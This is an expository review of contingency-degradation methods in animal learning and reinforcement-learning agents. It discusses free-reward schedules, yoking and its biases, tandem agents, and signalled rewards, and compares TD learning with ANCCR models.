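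During training every response had earned a reward, so the benefit of responding fell for both openings. Lowering both is a useful precaution, because a mouse that merely reacts to a change of schedule should react in both sessions. But it doesn't equalize the benefits, which fell by half for one response and almost to nothing for the other.

For an artificial agent that acts in discrete steps, rate-matched delivery is identical to the schedule with both probabilities at 0.04 if the experimenter delivers the 40 rewards at random. For an animal, the two methods differ in contiguity. A successful press produces water at once under Hammond's schedule, whereas rate-matched delivery can drop a pellet at any moment between responses, regardless of behaviour. Rate-matched delivery therefore loses much of the contiguity that Hammond's schedule preserves, but it holds the total number of rewards constant,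 which Hammond's schedule does not.

Some contiguity between responses and free outcomes remains by chance, and the amount depends on how fast the animal responds. In the mouse study, 7% of pellets fell within two seconds of a response. If responses came at random moments, that share would correspond to about two responses a minute. It would rise to 28% at 10 responses a minute and 63% at 30. For an animal that responds fast, free delivery could therefore be close to the original schedule in the animal's experience.

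It is uncertain whether such coincidences keep an animal responding. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* tested mice whose lever presses had produced a cue associated with reward. The experimenters then presented the cue independently of pressing. The mice that had pressed fastest were the most likely to press just before a cue by chance, yet their pressing fell the most, while the slowest mice's pressing didn't change. This suggests that coincidences did little to maintain pressing. The evidence is indirect because the fastest mice also had the most room to slow down, and a cue may not reinforce behaviour as strongly as food.

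An experimenter can prevent coincidences by withholding free outcomes for a short time after each response, but this creates a negative contingency, because responding can reduce the amount of food the animal gets. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* describes a schedule in which free pellets arrived about every 80 seconds on average, and each press on the active lever started a 20-second period in which no pellet was available. A mouse that pressed every 15 seconds could have gone without food indefinitely. A fall in pressing under this schedule would show that mice press less when pressing reduces their food, but not that they press less when pressing has no effect.

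The same study shows a problem with choosing one rate for a whole group. The experimenters based the 80-second interval on the lower quartile of earlier results, 22 pellets in 30 minutes. About three quarters of those results were at or above that level, and a mouse that had been earning 40 pellets would have had its food cut by almost half. Setting the rate separately for each mouse avoids this.

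Even when the free-reward rate is matched to each agent individually, the match is based on past behaviour, and behaviour may change during the test. Free rewards arrive at 40 per 1,000 steps whether or not the agent presses. Over the same 1,000 steps, a comparison agent with an intact contingency earns 60 rewards if it increases its pressing to 600 steps and 20 if it slows to 200. The two agents' totals match at the start but can then diverge, unless the experimenter replays one agent's reward times to the other.

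### Varying the share of reward that depends on the action

In 1974 Lattal changed the contingency gradually while keeping the number and timing of food deliveries almost constant. Pigeons pecked a key for food on an interval schedule. When each interval ended, the apparatus either delivered food immediately or held it until the next peck. Lattal could vary the proportion of deliveries that required a peck from all to none. Pecking slowed as that proportion fell.

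Suppose the 1,000-step agent presses at random on 40% of steps, and 40 rewards come due at random times. If every reward is held until a press, all 40 arrive on steps with a press, and ΔP is 0.10. If none is held, about 16 arrive on steps with a press by chance, and ΔP is zero. If half are held, those 20 arrive with a press, as do about eight of the other 20. The probability of reward is then 28/400, or 0.07, with a press and 12/600, or 0.02, without one, so ΔP is 0.05.

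Total reward stays close to 40 throughout, but the payoff of a press falls from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.04, as the algebra above requires. Lattal's method lets the experimenter test several strengths of contingency at nearly the same reward rate. A steady fall in responding as the dependent share falls is better evidence of sensitivity to contingency than a single comparison, where any difference between the two conditions could be responsible. But it does not separate the effect of contingency from the effect of payoff, because contingency and payoff fall together.

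The match also depends on the agent pressing often. An agent that presses on 40% of steps takes 1.5 steps on average to collect a held reward. When every reward depends on a press and the timer for the next reward stops during the wait, this agent gets about 38 rewards instead of 40. An agent that presses on 5% of steps waits 19 steps on average and gets only about 23, so making rewards free would raise its total by roughly three quarters.

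Kuroda, Cançado and colleagues (2013), in *Combinations of Response-Reinforcer Relations in Periodic and Aperiodic Schedules*, applied the method to four pigeons, setting the dependent share at 0, 10, 30, 70 and 100%. Each session had one part with a fixed interval between food deliveries and another with a variable interval. The comparison matters because, with a fixed interval, a bird can predict food from the time since the last delivery, whether or not it has to peck.

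### Free outcomes of a different kind

The schedules so far compare an agent that receives free outcomes with one that receives fewer or none. The two-outcome design, used in the marmoset experiments, gives free outcomes in both conditions and changes only their kind. Dickinson and Mulatero reported in 1989 that free food suppressed rats' responding more when it was the same food that the response earned. Perez and Dickinson recount a 1998 experiment in which Balleine and Dickinson found the same pattern. Each press had a 0.05 chance of earning food, and each second without a press had a 0.05 chance of bringing free food. The rats pressed faster when the two foods differed.

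In the cocaine study, one lever produced grain pellets and the other chocolate pellets, in separate daily sessions. For half the rats, the free pellets were grain in both sessions. A rat that pressed in half of a session's 1,200 seconds could therefore expect the following:

| | Earned pellets | Free pellets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grain lever (degraded) | 30 grain | 30 grain | 60 |
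| Chocolate lever (intact) | 30 chocolate | 30 grain | 60 |

The rat gets about 60 rewards in both sessions, and because both probabilities are 0.05, this total stays about the same even if the rat changes how often it presses. A difference between the levers therefore can't be due to the overall reward rate, general fullness or time at the feeder.

On the chocolate lever, a press adds a 0.05 chance of chocolate but removes a 0.05 chance of free grain. If both kinds of pellet are counted together, ΔP is zero on both levers. As Perez and Dickinson point out, pressing in the intact session changes which food arrives but no longer changes how much. Their simulated agent reproduces the rats' behaviour when they assume that it represents each outcome separately in memory and calculates a response strength for each.

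For an agent trained on a single sum of rewards, the contingency would be just as degraded in the supposedly intact condition as in the degraded one. The agent should stop pressing in both sessions, so an experimenter who looked only at the difference between them would wrongly conclude that it was insensitive to contingency.

The marmoset experiments kept ΔP above zero by making earned juice more likely than free juice. In *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, a touch in any second brought juice with probability 0.10, and a second without a touch brought free juice with probability 0.05. Even a monkey with no flavour preference therefore got more juice in total by touching, in both kinds of session. Degradation weakened the contingency for the degraded juice to a ΔP of 0.05, so the monkeys still had some reason to touch for it.

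That study also used a ratio score to account for the general decline in responding over the experiment. The score is the number of responses in the intact session divided by the total for both sessions. A monkey that makes 60 responses in the intact session and 40 in the degraded one scores 0.6, and it still scores 0.6 if both numbers later halve. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the monkey responded more in the intact session, however much its motivation has fallen overall.

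Comparisons with sessions that have no free juice need a further correction, because monkeys can't respond while they drink. Duan and colleagues removed the touchscreen target during each 10-second delivery and calculated responses per minute over the remaining time. Suppose a monkey touches the screen 12 times a minute whenever it can. In a 12-minute session with 12 earned deliveries and no free ones, drinking takes two minutes and the monkey makes 120 touches. With 8 earned and 22 free deliveries, drinking takes five minutes and the monkey makes 84 touches. The raw count falls by 30% even though the monkey responds at the same rate when it can.

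Duan and colleagues also adjusted the probability of free juice for each monkey so that it would notice the free deliveries without drinking so much that it stopped responding. Some monkeys mildly preferred one juice, and for them the experimenters always degraded the link between responding and the less preferred juice. This alone would bias the comparison towards finding an effect, so they expressed each response rate as a percentage of the same monkey's rate for the same juice in a session without free deliveries.

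Satiation with one particular food remains a possible explanation, as with the marmosets' strawberry juice. In the rat example, the animal receives 60 grain pellets while it works for grain, but only 30 chocolate pellets while it works for chocolate. Satiation is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the extra 30 pellets, at 45 milligrams each, weigh only 1.35 grams. When the same experimenters wanted rats to tire of one food, they gave each rat free access to 25 grams of it for an hour.

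A separate choice test provides a better check. After five days of degradation, the rats had both levers available for five minutes, and neither produced pellets. Without food, a rat could not tire of grain during the test or be distracted by deliveries. A preference for the chocolate lever would therefore have to come from the earlier sessions. Those sessions could still have caused a lasting change in how much the rat liked grain, since it had received three times as much grain as chocolate each day, but a preference test with both pellets freely available would detect that.

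In *Personality and predisposition to form habit behaviours during instrumental conditioning in horses*, Lansade, Marchand and colleagues (2017) combined two kinds of food with a fixed number of deliveries. They trained 29 ponies to touch a square object with their noses for pellets and a round object for oats. They then divided each 30-minute session into 600 three-second blocks and randomly chose 30 to contain food. With the square object, a pony received pellets in those blocks whether or not it touched the object. With the round object, it received oats if it touched the object and pellets if it didn't.

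Both sessions therefore contained 30 deliveries, and the pony's behaviour could shift the time of each by no more than about three seconds. The number was also close to that in training, when touches had produced food about once a minute. Lansade and colleagues worried that free food might encourage a pony to explore the table instead of touching the object, but this effect should have been similar in both sessions.

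The ponies as a group were sensitive to the degraded contingency. Lansade and colleagues degraded the link between the square object and pellets for every pony, to compare individuals under identical conditions. A preference for oats or for the round object could therefore have produced the same result, although in a preliminary experiment 16 other horses showed no preference between the foods, and the choice of food for the degraded link had no effect. Satiation with pellets is a weaker objection, since each delivery was eight grams and a whole session of pellets came to 240 grams, a small amount for a pony.

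## How yoking works and the bias it can introduce

Rate-matched delivery sets the free rewards in advance, so the two agents' reward totals diverge when either agent changes how often it presses. Yoking avoids this by taking an agent whose presses still produce rewards and copying its rewards to a second agent. The first is called the *contingent* agent and the second the *yoked* agent.

### The procedure

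For a degradation test, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train both agents on the same schedule until they press at similar rates.
2. Let the contingent agent keep earning rewards, and record the time of each one.
3. Disconnect the yoked agent's lever and deliver a reward at each recorded time, whatever the agent is doing.
4. Compare how often the two agents press, each relative to its own rate before the lever was disconnected.

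The agents can run side by side, or the yoked agent can run later from the recording. Suppose the contingent agent presses on 400 of 1,000 steps and earns 40 rewards, the first three at steps 17, 30 and 64. The yoked agent also gets 40 rewards, at the same steps. If the contingent agent slows down and earns only 20, the yoked agent also gets only those 20, again at the same steps.

Yoking lowers the expected reward from a press, as does any zero-contingency schedule that keeps total reward the same. It also rewards the agent on steps without a press, which never happens to the contingent agent.

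*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* makes a related point about experiments that reward pigeons for varying their sequences of pecks. A contingent bird that repeats itself gets no food, which can make its behaviour more variable. A yoked bird can repeat one sequence indefinitely and still eat. The yoke therefore controls for intermittent or delayed food, but not for the extinction of particular responses.

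The best-known use of yoking is in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967). The experimenters held dogs in a harness and gave both dogs in each pair the same series of shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head, while its yoked partner's panel did nothing. A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had controlled their shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had not been shocked before, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn.

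Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, attributed the yoked dogs' failure to their having learned from the earlier, uncontrollable shocks that nothing they did mattered. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), a study that yokes two copies of a language model, recounts that Maier and Seligman eventually concluded that passivity is the default response to uncontrollable shock and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it. The yoked comparison had shown that control made a difference, but not which dog's learning was responsible. A degradation test should therefore compare each agent with its own earlier rate of pressing as well as with its partner.

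### Yoking an animal to itself

An experimenter can also use the same animal in both roles. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, did this with eight mice to find out why punishment suppresses pressing. Each session had four pairs of five-minute periods, with one lever available in the first period of each pair and another in the second. Both levers produced food on the same interval schedule, with an average interval of 30 seconds. On the first lever, every eighth press also produced a half-second shock. When the mouse had the second lever, the apparatus repeated these shocks at the same points in the period, regardless of pressing.

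Over three days, the mice pressed the first lever less than the second (p < 0.001), and the gap widened. Their preference for the second lever stayed at or above its level at the end of training. If the mice had slowed down because shock frightened them or the presence of a lever had come to predict shock, they should have pressed both levers less.

The experimenter has to make the recording before replaying it, so the punished lever always came first in each ten-minute pair. This order is unlikely to explain the result, because growing tiredness or fullness would reduce pressing on the second lever, the opposite of what happened.

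Contiguity is harder to rule out. Every shock on the first lever coincided with a press. The mice had to reach at least 12 presses a minute on each lever in training, but if they pressed at random moments at that rate, only about 18% of the replayed shocks would fall within a second after a press. A mouse that avoided whatever it was doing when a shock arrived would therefore also press less on the first lever only. The experiment shows that the relation between pressing and shock matters, but this relation includes contiguity as well as contingency.

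### Church's objection

The psychologist Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that when the contingent and yoked subjects are different animals, ordinary individual variation can produce a difference between the groups even if contingency has no effect. Using one animal in both roles largely avoids this problem.

Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, explains the asymmetry behind this. The shocks stop for both animals when the contingent animal makes the required response, but the yoked animal's response doesn't stop them. In Willner's procedure, a headless cockroach with one leg left hangs from a mount over a dish of salt water, and both animals in a pair get a shock whenever the contingent animal's leg touches the water. In an easy version of the task, the contingent animals' legs were in the water for about 7 seconds a minute over the first 15 minutes, compared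 with about 42 for their yoked partners, a difference that looks like learning.

Suppose, however, that no cockroach learns anything. A shock makes the leg lift by reflex, and then the leg sinks back. It stays up for nine seconds after the latest shock in sensitive animals and for one second in insensitive ones. The contingent animal receives one shock for each second its leg is in the water.

A sensitive contingent animal spends one second with its leg in the water, gets a shock, and keeps its leg up for the next nine. Its leg is in the water 10% of the time. An insensitive one alternates between one second down and one second up, so its leg is in the water 50% of the time. If half of all animals are sensitive and the experimenter assigns them at random, four kinds of pair are equally common:

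| Contingent animal | Yoked animal | Time between shocks | Contingent leg in water | Yoked leg in water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 10 seconds | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 10 seconds | 10% | 90% |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 2 seconds | 50% | 0% |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 2 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | | 30% | 37.5% |

The contingent group performs better by 7.5 percentage points, although every animal follows the same kind of fixed reflex, because the two mixed pairs do not cancel out. An insensitive yoked animal with a sensitive partner gets far too few shocks to keep its leg up, so its time in the water rises from the 50% it would have had in the contingent role to 90%. A sensitive yoked animal with an insensitive partner gets more shocks than it needs, but it would have kept its leg up 90% of the time in the contingent role, so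 it can improve by only 10 points.

Adding more pairs does not reduce the bias. With 4,000 pairs the expected difference is still 7.5 points, and the smaller standard error makes the experimenter more likely to mistake the difference for learning. Swapping the roles within each pair does not reduce it either, because the table already includes the mixed pair in both arrangements. The size of the bias depends on how much individuals differ. If the reflex lasted four seconds in one kind of animal and two in the other, the difference would be less than 2 points.

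A similar mismatch could arise with food. A rat that presses mainly when hungry gets its pellets when it values them most, while its yoked partner gets pellets whether or not it is hungry. If a valued pellet makes a rat more active for a while, contingent rats could press more than yoked ones without having learned anything about the lever.

### Remedies in animal experiments

One remedy is to pair animals that are alike. *Slow Breathing Can Be Operantly Conditioned in the Rat* describes rats that could turn off a strobe light by breathing slowly, while yoked rats saw the same flashes however they breathed. The experimenters paired littermates, assigned the roles at random and excluded pairs whose breathing rates beforehand differed by more than 20 breaths a minute.

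If experimenters could match cockroaches perfectly on the duration of the reflex, only the first and last kinds of pair in the table would remain, and both groups would average 30%. But to remove the bias, they have to match the trait that causes it. Two cockroaches that hold their legs at the same height before the first shock may still react to shock very differently, and two rats that breathe at the same rate may not be equally disturbed by a strobe light.

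Another approach is to train opposite responses. Willner found that headless cockroaches shocked for holding a leg out of the water could also learn to lower it, which should be impossible if shock only ever lifts the leg. With short shocks, contingent animals kept the leg in the water for about 40 seconds a minute, and their yoked partners for about 21. With shocks ten times as long, the contingent animals kept it there for about 49 seconds.

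This is evidence for learning, but the improvement with longer shocks weakens that evidence. Willner noticed that the longer shocks also made the leg twitch downwards and that a continuous series of them gradually pushed it down. A more complicated reflex could therefore still explain both results.

Experimenters can also give the yoked animals control afterwards. In the reflex example, these animals should then perform as the contingent group did, because the earlier shocks haven't changed them. Willner's yoked cockroaches did worse on both the lifting and lowering tasks than the contingent group had in its first 15 minutes, and the impairment on the lifting task could last up to an hour. So the earlier shocks had affected them in some way. Willner thought the most likely explanation was habituation, a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus, but could not say why the contingent animals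 didn't show it too. He also left open whether the headless cockroach learns at all.

### What changes with copies of an agent

An experimenter can match trained agents exactly by copying one agent's weights and assigning one copy to each role. In the cockroach example, the equivalent would be making the two animals in every pair identical. Schulz argues that copying removes Church's bias, because the copies then differ only because of the manipulation and random draws, and random draws do not systematically favour either copy.

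The copies need different random seeds, the numbers that determine their chance choices. Suppose both start with the same weights and seed in the same room, and the room's own chance events are also identical. They make the same first choice, see the same result and receive the same reward, so all their later choices match too. Because the yoked copy presses on the same steps as its partner, every replayed reward comes where an earned one would have come, and the yoked copy's obtained ΔP is 0.10 even though its lever does nothing. Different seeds are not enough if the agent always picks its top-ranked action and the environment has no chance events. The experimenter then has to add randomness or start the copies in different positions.

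The experimenter can replay one recording to many yoked copies, each with a new seed. In the 1,000-step example, an average of 16 of the 40 rewards land on a press, with a standard deviation of about 3 across copies, so one copy might get 13 or 19. The average over 20 copies has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. But all 20 copies share one contingent agent's rewards, so they are not 20 independent comparisons. Ten contingent runs with 20 yoked copies each provide ten independent comparisons.

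Repeating runs makes the average more precise, but each run still contains chance pairings that can encourage a learning copy to keep pressing. People can also fail to notice a yoke. *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* describes an earlier experiment in which yoked participants intermittently lost control of their outcomes but received rewards and losses as often as their partners. At the end, they did not report having less control. Participants did report less control in the later study, which reduced reward frequency along with the contingency. Matched reward may therefore make a broken contingency harder to detect, which is a reason to run a degradation test for longer.

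The timing of the copied rewards also still depends on the contingent copy's choices. Suppose an agent with frozen weights repeats its last action after a reward, and otherwise presses or not with equal probability. If 20% of the contingent copy's presses produce a reward, it presses on about 56% of steps, because every reward makes it press again. The yoked copy presses on 50%, because a reward is as likely to make it repeat a pause as a press. The link between pressing and reward causes this difference, but the agent produces it by reacting only to the last step, without estimating what would happen if it didn't press.

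A larger problem arises when actions change what the agent sees. If two copies of the agent described earlier that collects keys and opens chests are yoked, the contingent copy may earn a reward for opening a chest at step 40. Its partner receives a reward at the same step, when it may be in an empty corridor. If the partner is still learning, it may start returning to the corridor, and it will then open fewer chests because it is somewhere else. The yoke has broken the link between reward and place as well as between reward and action. In a game that ends when the agent reaches a coin, the contingent copy may also finish while its partner is halfway through the level, and the recording has no rewards for the partner's remaining steps.

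A single room with a fixed view and a lever avoids most of these difficulties, because both copies see the same scene whatever they do. In a larger environment, it helps to calculate the yoked copy's obtained ΔP separately for each kind of situation and to check where that copy was when the replayed rewards arrived.

### Yoking rewards, observations or actions

An experimenter could instead keep the yoked agent in the right place by showing it everything its partner sees, but that changes the experiment. *Yoking-Based Identification of Learning Behavior in Artificial and Biological Agents* (Baum, Schattenhofer and colleagues, 2022) treats inputs, rewards and actions as separate things that two agents can share, alone or in combination. The following combinations matter most for a degradation test. The ΔP values assume the 1,000-step example, with a yoked agent that presses independently of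 its partner wherever it can choose.

| What the yoked agent shares | What it chooses | ΔP in its experience | What can cause a difference from its partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards | Its actions, which still affect what it sees | About 0 | Loss of control over reward |
| Rewards and observations | Its actions, which affect nothing | About 0 | Loss of control over reward and surroundings |
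| Rewards, observations and actions | Nothing during training | 0.10 | Learning from another agent's choices |

A yoked agent that receives its partner's observations loses control over what it sees as well as over reward. It may choose to turn left but see the view turn right because its partner turned right. A fall in lever pressing could then reflect general confusion about what its actions do. Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens had this structure. One kitten moved about, and the apparatus carried its partner along so that both received the same visual input. Only the kitten that moved itself acquired adequate vision. The experiment tested what self-produced movement contributes to vision and did not involve reward.

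When the agents share actions as well, the yoked agent trains on its partner's whole record, so ΔP in its data is the same as for the contingent agent. This restores the relation between pressing and reward, but the yoked agent loses the opportunity to choose which actions to try.

Baum and colleagues use this kind of yoking to identify how an animal learns. They force a candidate learning algorithm through the actions, observations and rewards of the agent they are studying. A simulated learner that chose its own actions would soon have a different history from the animal's, and its later behaviour might differ for that reason alone. Yoking equalizes experience so that the remaining differences come from the learning rule. In a synthetic task where they knew the correct algorithm, yoking identified it more reliably than an unconstrained comparison did. They then applied the method to Goffin's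 cockatoos solving a physical puzzle.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modelled their *tandem* agents on the kittens. An active agent played an Atari game and learned from its play, while a passive agent with the same design trained on the same data in the same order. Both learned to estimate the value of each action and normally chose the one with the highest estimate. The passive agent played only in separate evaluations and did not learn from them. Across 57 games, passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for their active partners.

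The two agents started with different random weights, so individual differences might have contributed. To remove them, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent partway and then copied it, so both had the same weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy's performance declined rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues favour the explanation that the data contain few examples of actions the active agent rarely takes, so the passive network has to extrapolate their values and sometimes estimates them too high. An active agent that overestimates an action tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate, but a passive agent can't do this, so the error remains until it plays for itself. Several results support this explanation. Passive agents did better, relative to their partners, when the active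 agent took more random actions. More training updates on the same data made them worse. When an agent generated 10–20% of its own training data, the performance gap shrank substantially, and when it generated half, the gap disappeared.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same problem in DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and trains on those predictions. They compared active agents, tandem agents and passive agents that had all of the active agent's data from the start, on 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. The tandem and passive agents tended to do worse than the active ones, and their predictions were less accurate in the situations they reached during evaluation.

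In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how often the training data covered each place on an agent's final route. The median was 650 visits for the active agent and 37 for the tandem agent, which had gone to places the active agent had seldom visited. An agent that could request extra experience where its predictions were poor matched the active agent's performance with new interactions equal to 6% of the original data.

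Experiments with tandem agents test passive learning. A tandem agent can fail even though every reward in its training data depends on the recorded action, so its failure is not evidence that it is sensitive to contingency. Success is not evidence of insensitivity either, because the contingency in its data is intact. A degradation test needs an agent that keeps choosing its own actions while the experimenter replays only the rewards.

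## Signalled and unsignalled free outcomes

Yoking holds total reward constant, but it both breaks the contingency and lowers the payoff of a press. Signalling allows a comparison between groups with the same total reward and the same payoff per press. Both groups work on the same schedule of earned and free outcomes, but a cue, such as a short tone, precedes each free outcome for only one group.

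Suppose two rats spend 1,000 one-second periods on Hammond's zero-contingency schedule. Each period brings a pellet with probability 0.10 whether or not the rat presses, so ΔP is zero and each rat gets 100 pellets on average. For the signalled rat, a tone sounds just before each free pellet. If the unsignalled rat presses less, the cause can't be fullness, the total amount of food, the payoff of a press or ΔP, because these are the same for both rats.

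The comparison therefore shows whether free food reduces pressing merely because there is more food or because the free food is unpredicted. It can't show that a rat responds to ΔP itself.

### Evidence from lever pressing

Hammond and Weinberg (1984) found that free rewards suppressed rats' lever pressing when they brought the correlation between pressing and reward down to zero, but that signalling those rewards removed the suppression. Dickinson and Charnock (1985) found in two experiments that free saccharin reduced pressing less when it was signalled. Fullness or time spent drinking might explain why signalled saccharin reduced pressing at all, but they don't explain why unsignalled saccharin reduced it more.

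A rat that gets free food without warning has reason to keep checking the tray, whereas a rat that hears a tone before the food can leave the tray alone until the tone sounds. The signal may therefore give the rat more time to press the lever without changing what it has learned about the lever.

One experiment avoids part of this problem by giving the free food when there was no lever to press. Dickinson, Watt and Varga, in *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, trained hungry rats to press for food that arrived 32 seconds after the press. Rats learned better if they spent time in the chamber without the lever before each session, but free food during that time reduced the benefit. In a second experiment, a brief sound that signalled the free food improved later learning. The free food couldn't have interrupted pressing or weakened its contingency,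 because the lever was withdrawn. It must have had a lasting effect that interfered with learning about the lever, and the sound reduced that effect. The most likely cause is an association between the chamber and food, although a habit of waiting at the tray could also have carried over.

### An odour experiment with matched rewards

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on cues, in which the animals' actions had no effect on reward. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) held mice still by the head, presented odours and measured how much the mice licked a spout in anticipation of water. Odour A came on 40% of trials and led to a drop of water 75% of the time, 3.5 seconds after the odour began. Odour B came on 20% of trials and never led to water, and the other 40% of trials were blank.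 ΔP for odour A was therefore 0.75 − 0 = 0.75.

After five sessions, Qian and colleagues split the mice into three groups. One group continued as before. The second received water without a cue on 75% of the formerly blank trials. The third received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, signalled it with the same timing as odour A. Two thirds of the trials without odour A had been blank, so the probability of water without odour A rose to 2/3 × 0.75, or 0.50, in both groups with extra water.

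| Group | Mice | P(water given odour A) | P(water without odour A) | ΔP | Licking after odour A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra water | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | Unchanged |
| Extra water, unsignalled | 11 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Fell |
| Extra water, signalled by odour C | 12 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Unchanged |

By the last of five further sessions, the unsignalled group licked less after odour A than either other group (p = 0.001 against the group with no extra water and p = 0.008 against the signalled group). The signalled group didn't differ reliably from the group with no extra water (p = 0.77). The unsignalled group also licked more between trials, as if they expected water at any moment. When Qian and colleagues removed the extra water, licking after odour A recovered at once.

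The signalled group is the most direct evidence that satiety did not cause the unsignalled group to lick less, since the signalled mice received the same extra water and kept licking. Without that comparison, satiety would have been a serious objection, because the unsignalled group received twice as many rewards per session as mice given no extra water. Qian and colleagues also pointed out that all the mice still drank about a millilitre of water after each session, and that from the second session of degradation onwards the unsignalled group licked less even in the early trials, before receiving much water.

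The same result counts against ΔP as a complete account of responding, because ΔP fell by the same amount in both groups. A retrospective measure has the same problem, because half of all rewards followed odour A in both groups. So does Gallistel's ratio of waiting times, because the average interval between rewards and the wait from odour A to the next reward were also the same. All three measures compare the odour with an average over the rest of the session, and none depends on whether the mouse could predict the other rewards.

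### Competition from the context

One explanation is that the chamber and the action compete for credit. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* makes this competition explicit by describing the rat's problem as distinguishing P(outcome | action + context) from P(outcome | context).

The Rescorla–Wagner model turns this idea into numbers. It gives each cue a strength, adds up the strengths of everything present and adjusts them until the sum matches the average outcome. The press and the chamber can both be treated as cues. In the example with two rats, the strengths should settle as follows:

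| What is present | Chance of a pellet, unsignalled | Chance of a pellet, signalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamber alone | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chamber and tone | Does not occur | 1 |
| Chamber and press | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the unsignalled rat, the chamber alone acquires a strength of 0.10. That accounts for all the food that follows a press, so the press has a strength of zero. For the signalled rat, food never comes without a press or a tone, so the chamber's strength falls to zero. The free pellets strengthen the tone instead, and the press keeps its full 0.10. The model predicts that a signal should remove the suppression completely, as Hammond and Weinberg found, even though ΔP is zero throughout.

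This account does not easily explain degradation that affects only one kind of reward. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, played rats a tone and a burst of noise, each lasting 20 seconds. One sound led to grain pellets half the time and the other to sugar water. The experimenters then began delivering one of the two foods between sounds as well, at the same average rate as during them. The rats' visits to the food port fell more during the sound paired with that food. If the chamber had simply become a better predictor of reward in general, visits should have fallen equally during both sounds.

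Garr and colleagues also report that neither the context nor satiety explained the selective effect. However, responding weakened somewhat for both sounds, which a general association between the chamber and reward could explain. A context that predicted grain and sugar water separately could explain more, but the model would then need a separate strength for each food, as in the two-outcome designs described earlier.

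### The value of waiting

Qian and colleagues explain their results with temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A TD learner estimates the *value* of each moment, which is the reward it expects from then on, with distant reward counting for less. It learns from the error in this estimate:

TD error = reward now + γ × value of the next moment − value of the present moment

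The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly future reward loses value. When odour A begins, no water has arrived yet, so the error is the jump in value from just before the odour to just after it. The value just after the odour is nearly the same in every group, because odour A always means a 75% chance of water in 3.5 seconds, so the jump can be smaller only if the value was higher just before the odour.

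Unsignalled water raises that earlier value, because water might arrive during any quiet moment. If odour C always comes first, a quiet moment means no water will come for at least 3.5 seconds. The simulations used a discount factor of 0.925 per fifth of a second, which makes water 3.5 seconds away worth about a quarter as much as water now. Quiet moments are therefore worth less in the signalled group, so odour A still brings a large jump in value. Qian and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons, which many researchers think carries the TD error, in 13 of the mice. The response to odour A fell more in the eight mice given unsignalled water than in the five given signalled water.

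The explanation depends on how the learner represents the interval between trials. Qian and colleagues compared four versions:

- If the learner has no representation of the interval, its value there is always zero, and extra water changes nothing.
- If the learner times the interval perfectly, the response to odour A falls in both groups, because the time to the next reward is the same whether or not odour C announces it.
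- If the learner treats the whole session as a single context, the response falls more in the unsignalled group. To match the size of the effect, though, this version needs steeper discounting than earlier studies had measured.
- If the learner is unsure whether it is early or late in the interval, and grows more confident that the next trial is near, the model matches the data with ordinary discounting.

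Licking after odour B supports the last version. In the group with unsignalled water, the mice stopped licking when they smelled odour B, then gradually resumed over several seconds. Odour B meant that the next reward was at least a trial away, so a learner whose expectation builds up during the wait should behave this way, while a learner with one fixed value for the context should not.

Qian and colleagues built those four representations by hand, but they also trained small recurrent neural networks, with up to 50 units, to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. The networks reproduced the difference between signalled and unsignalled water, and their internal activity came to resemble the uncertain learner's. An artificial system can thus develop the representation it needs without a designer's help, at least in a task this simple.

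The account overlaps with context competition, since both hold that unsignalled reward makes uneventful time more valuable. It also suggests a link to actions, because Qian and colleagues point out that the TD error can be used to estimate an action's *advantage*. The advantage is the value of taking the action minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation, and many reinforcement-learning agents use it to choose actions.

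Suppose an agent presses on 40% of steps, a press yields an average reward of 0.10, and other steps yield none. Its expected reward per step is 0.04, so, looking one step ahead, pressing has an advantage of 0.06 and not pressing has an advantage of −0.04. The difference is 0.10, the same as ΔP. If free rewards raise the average reward for not pressing to 0.10, every step yields 0.10 on average and both advantages are zero. But this extension to actions is theoretical. The mice could not change when water came, so the experiment didn't test whether a signal protects an action in the same way.

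### Learning backwards from rewards

In a rival account, animals learn by looking back from each reward to what came before it. The best-developed version is a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). Garr and colleagues argue that it captures nearly all of their results, including the selective effect, better than standard TD learning. Qian and colleagues reply that both their uncertain learner and their neural networks can also reproduce those findings.

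The original ANCCR model wrongly predicts the result for the signalled group. Rewards that follow odour A make up the same share of all rewards whether or not odour C signals the rest, so the model predicts a similar fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of its parameters, and none reproduced the pattern they observed.

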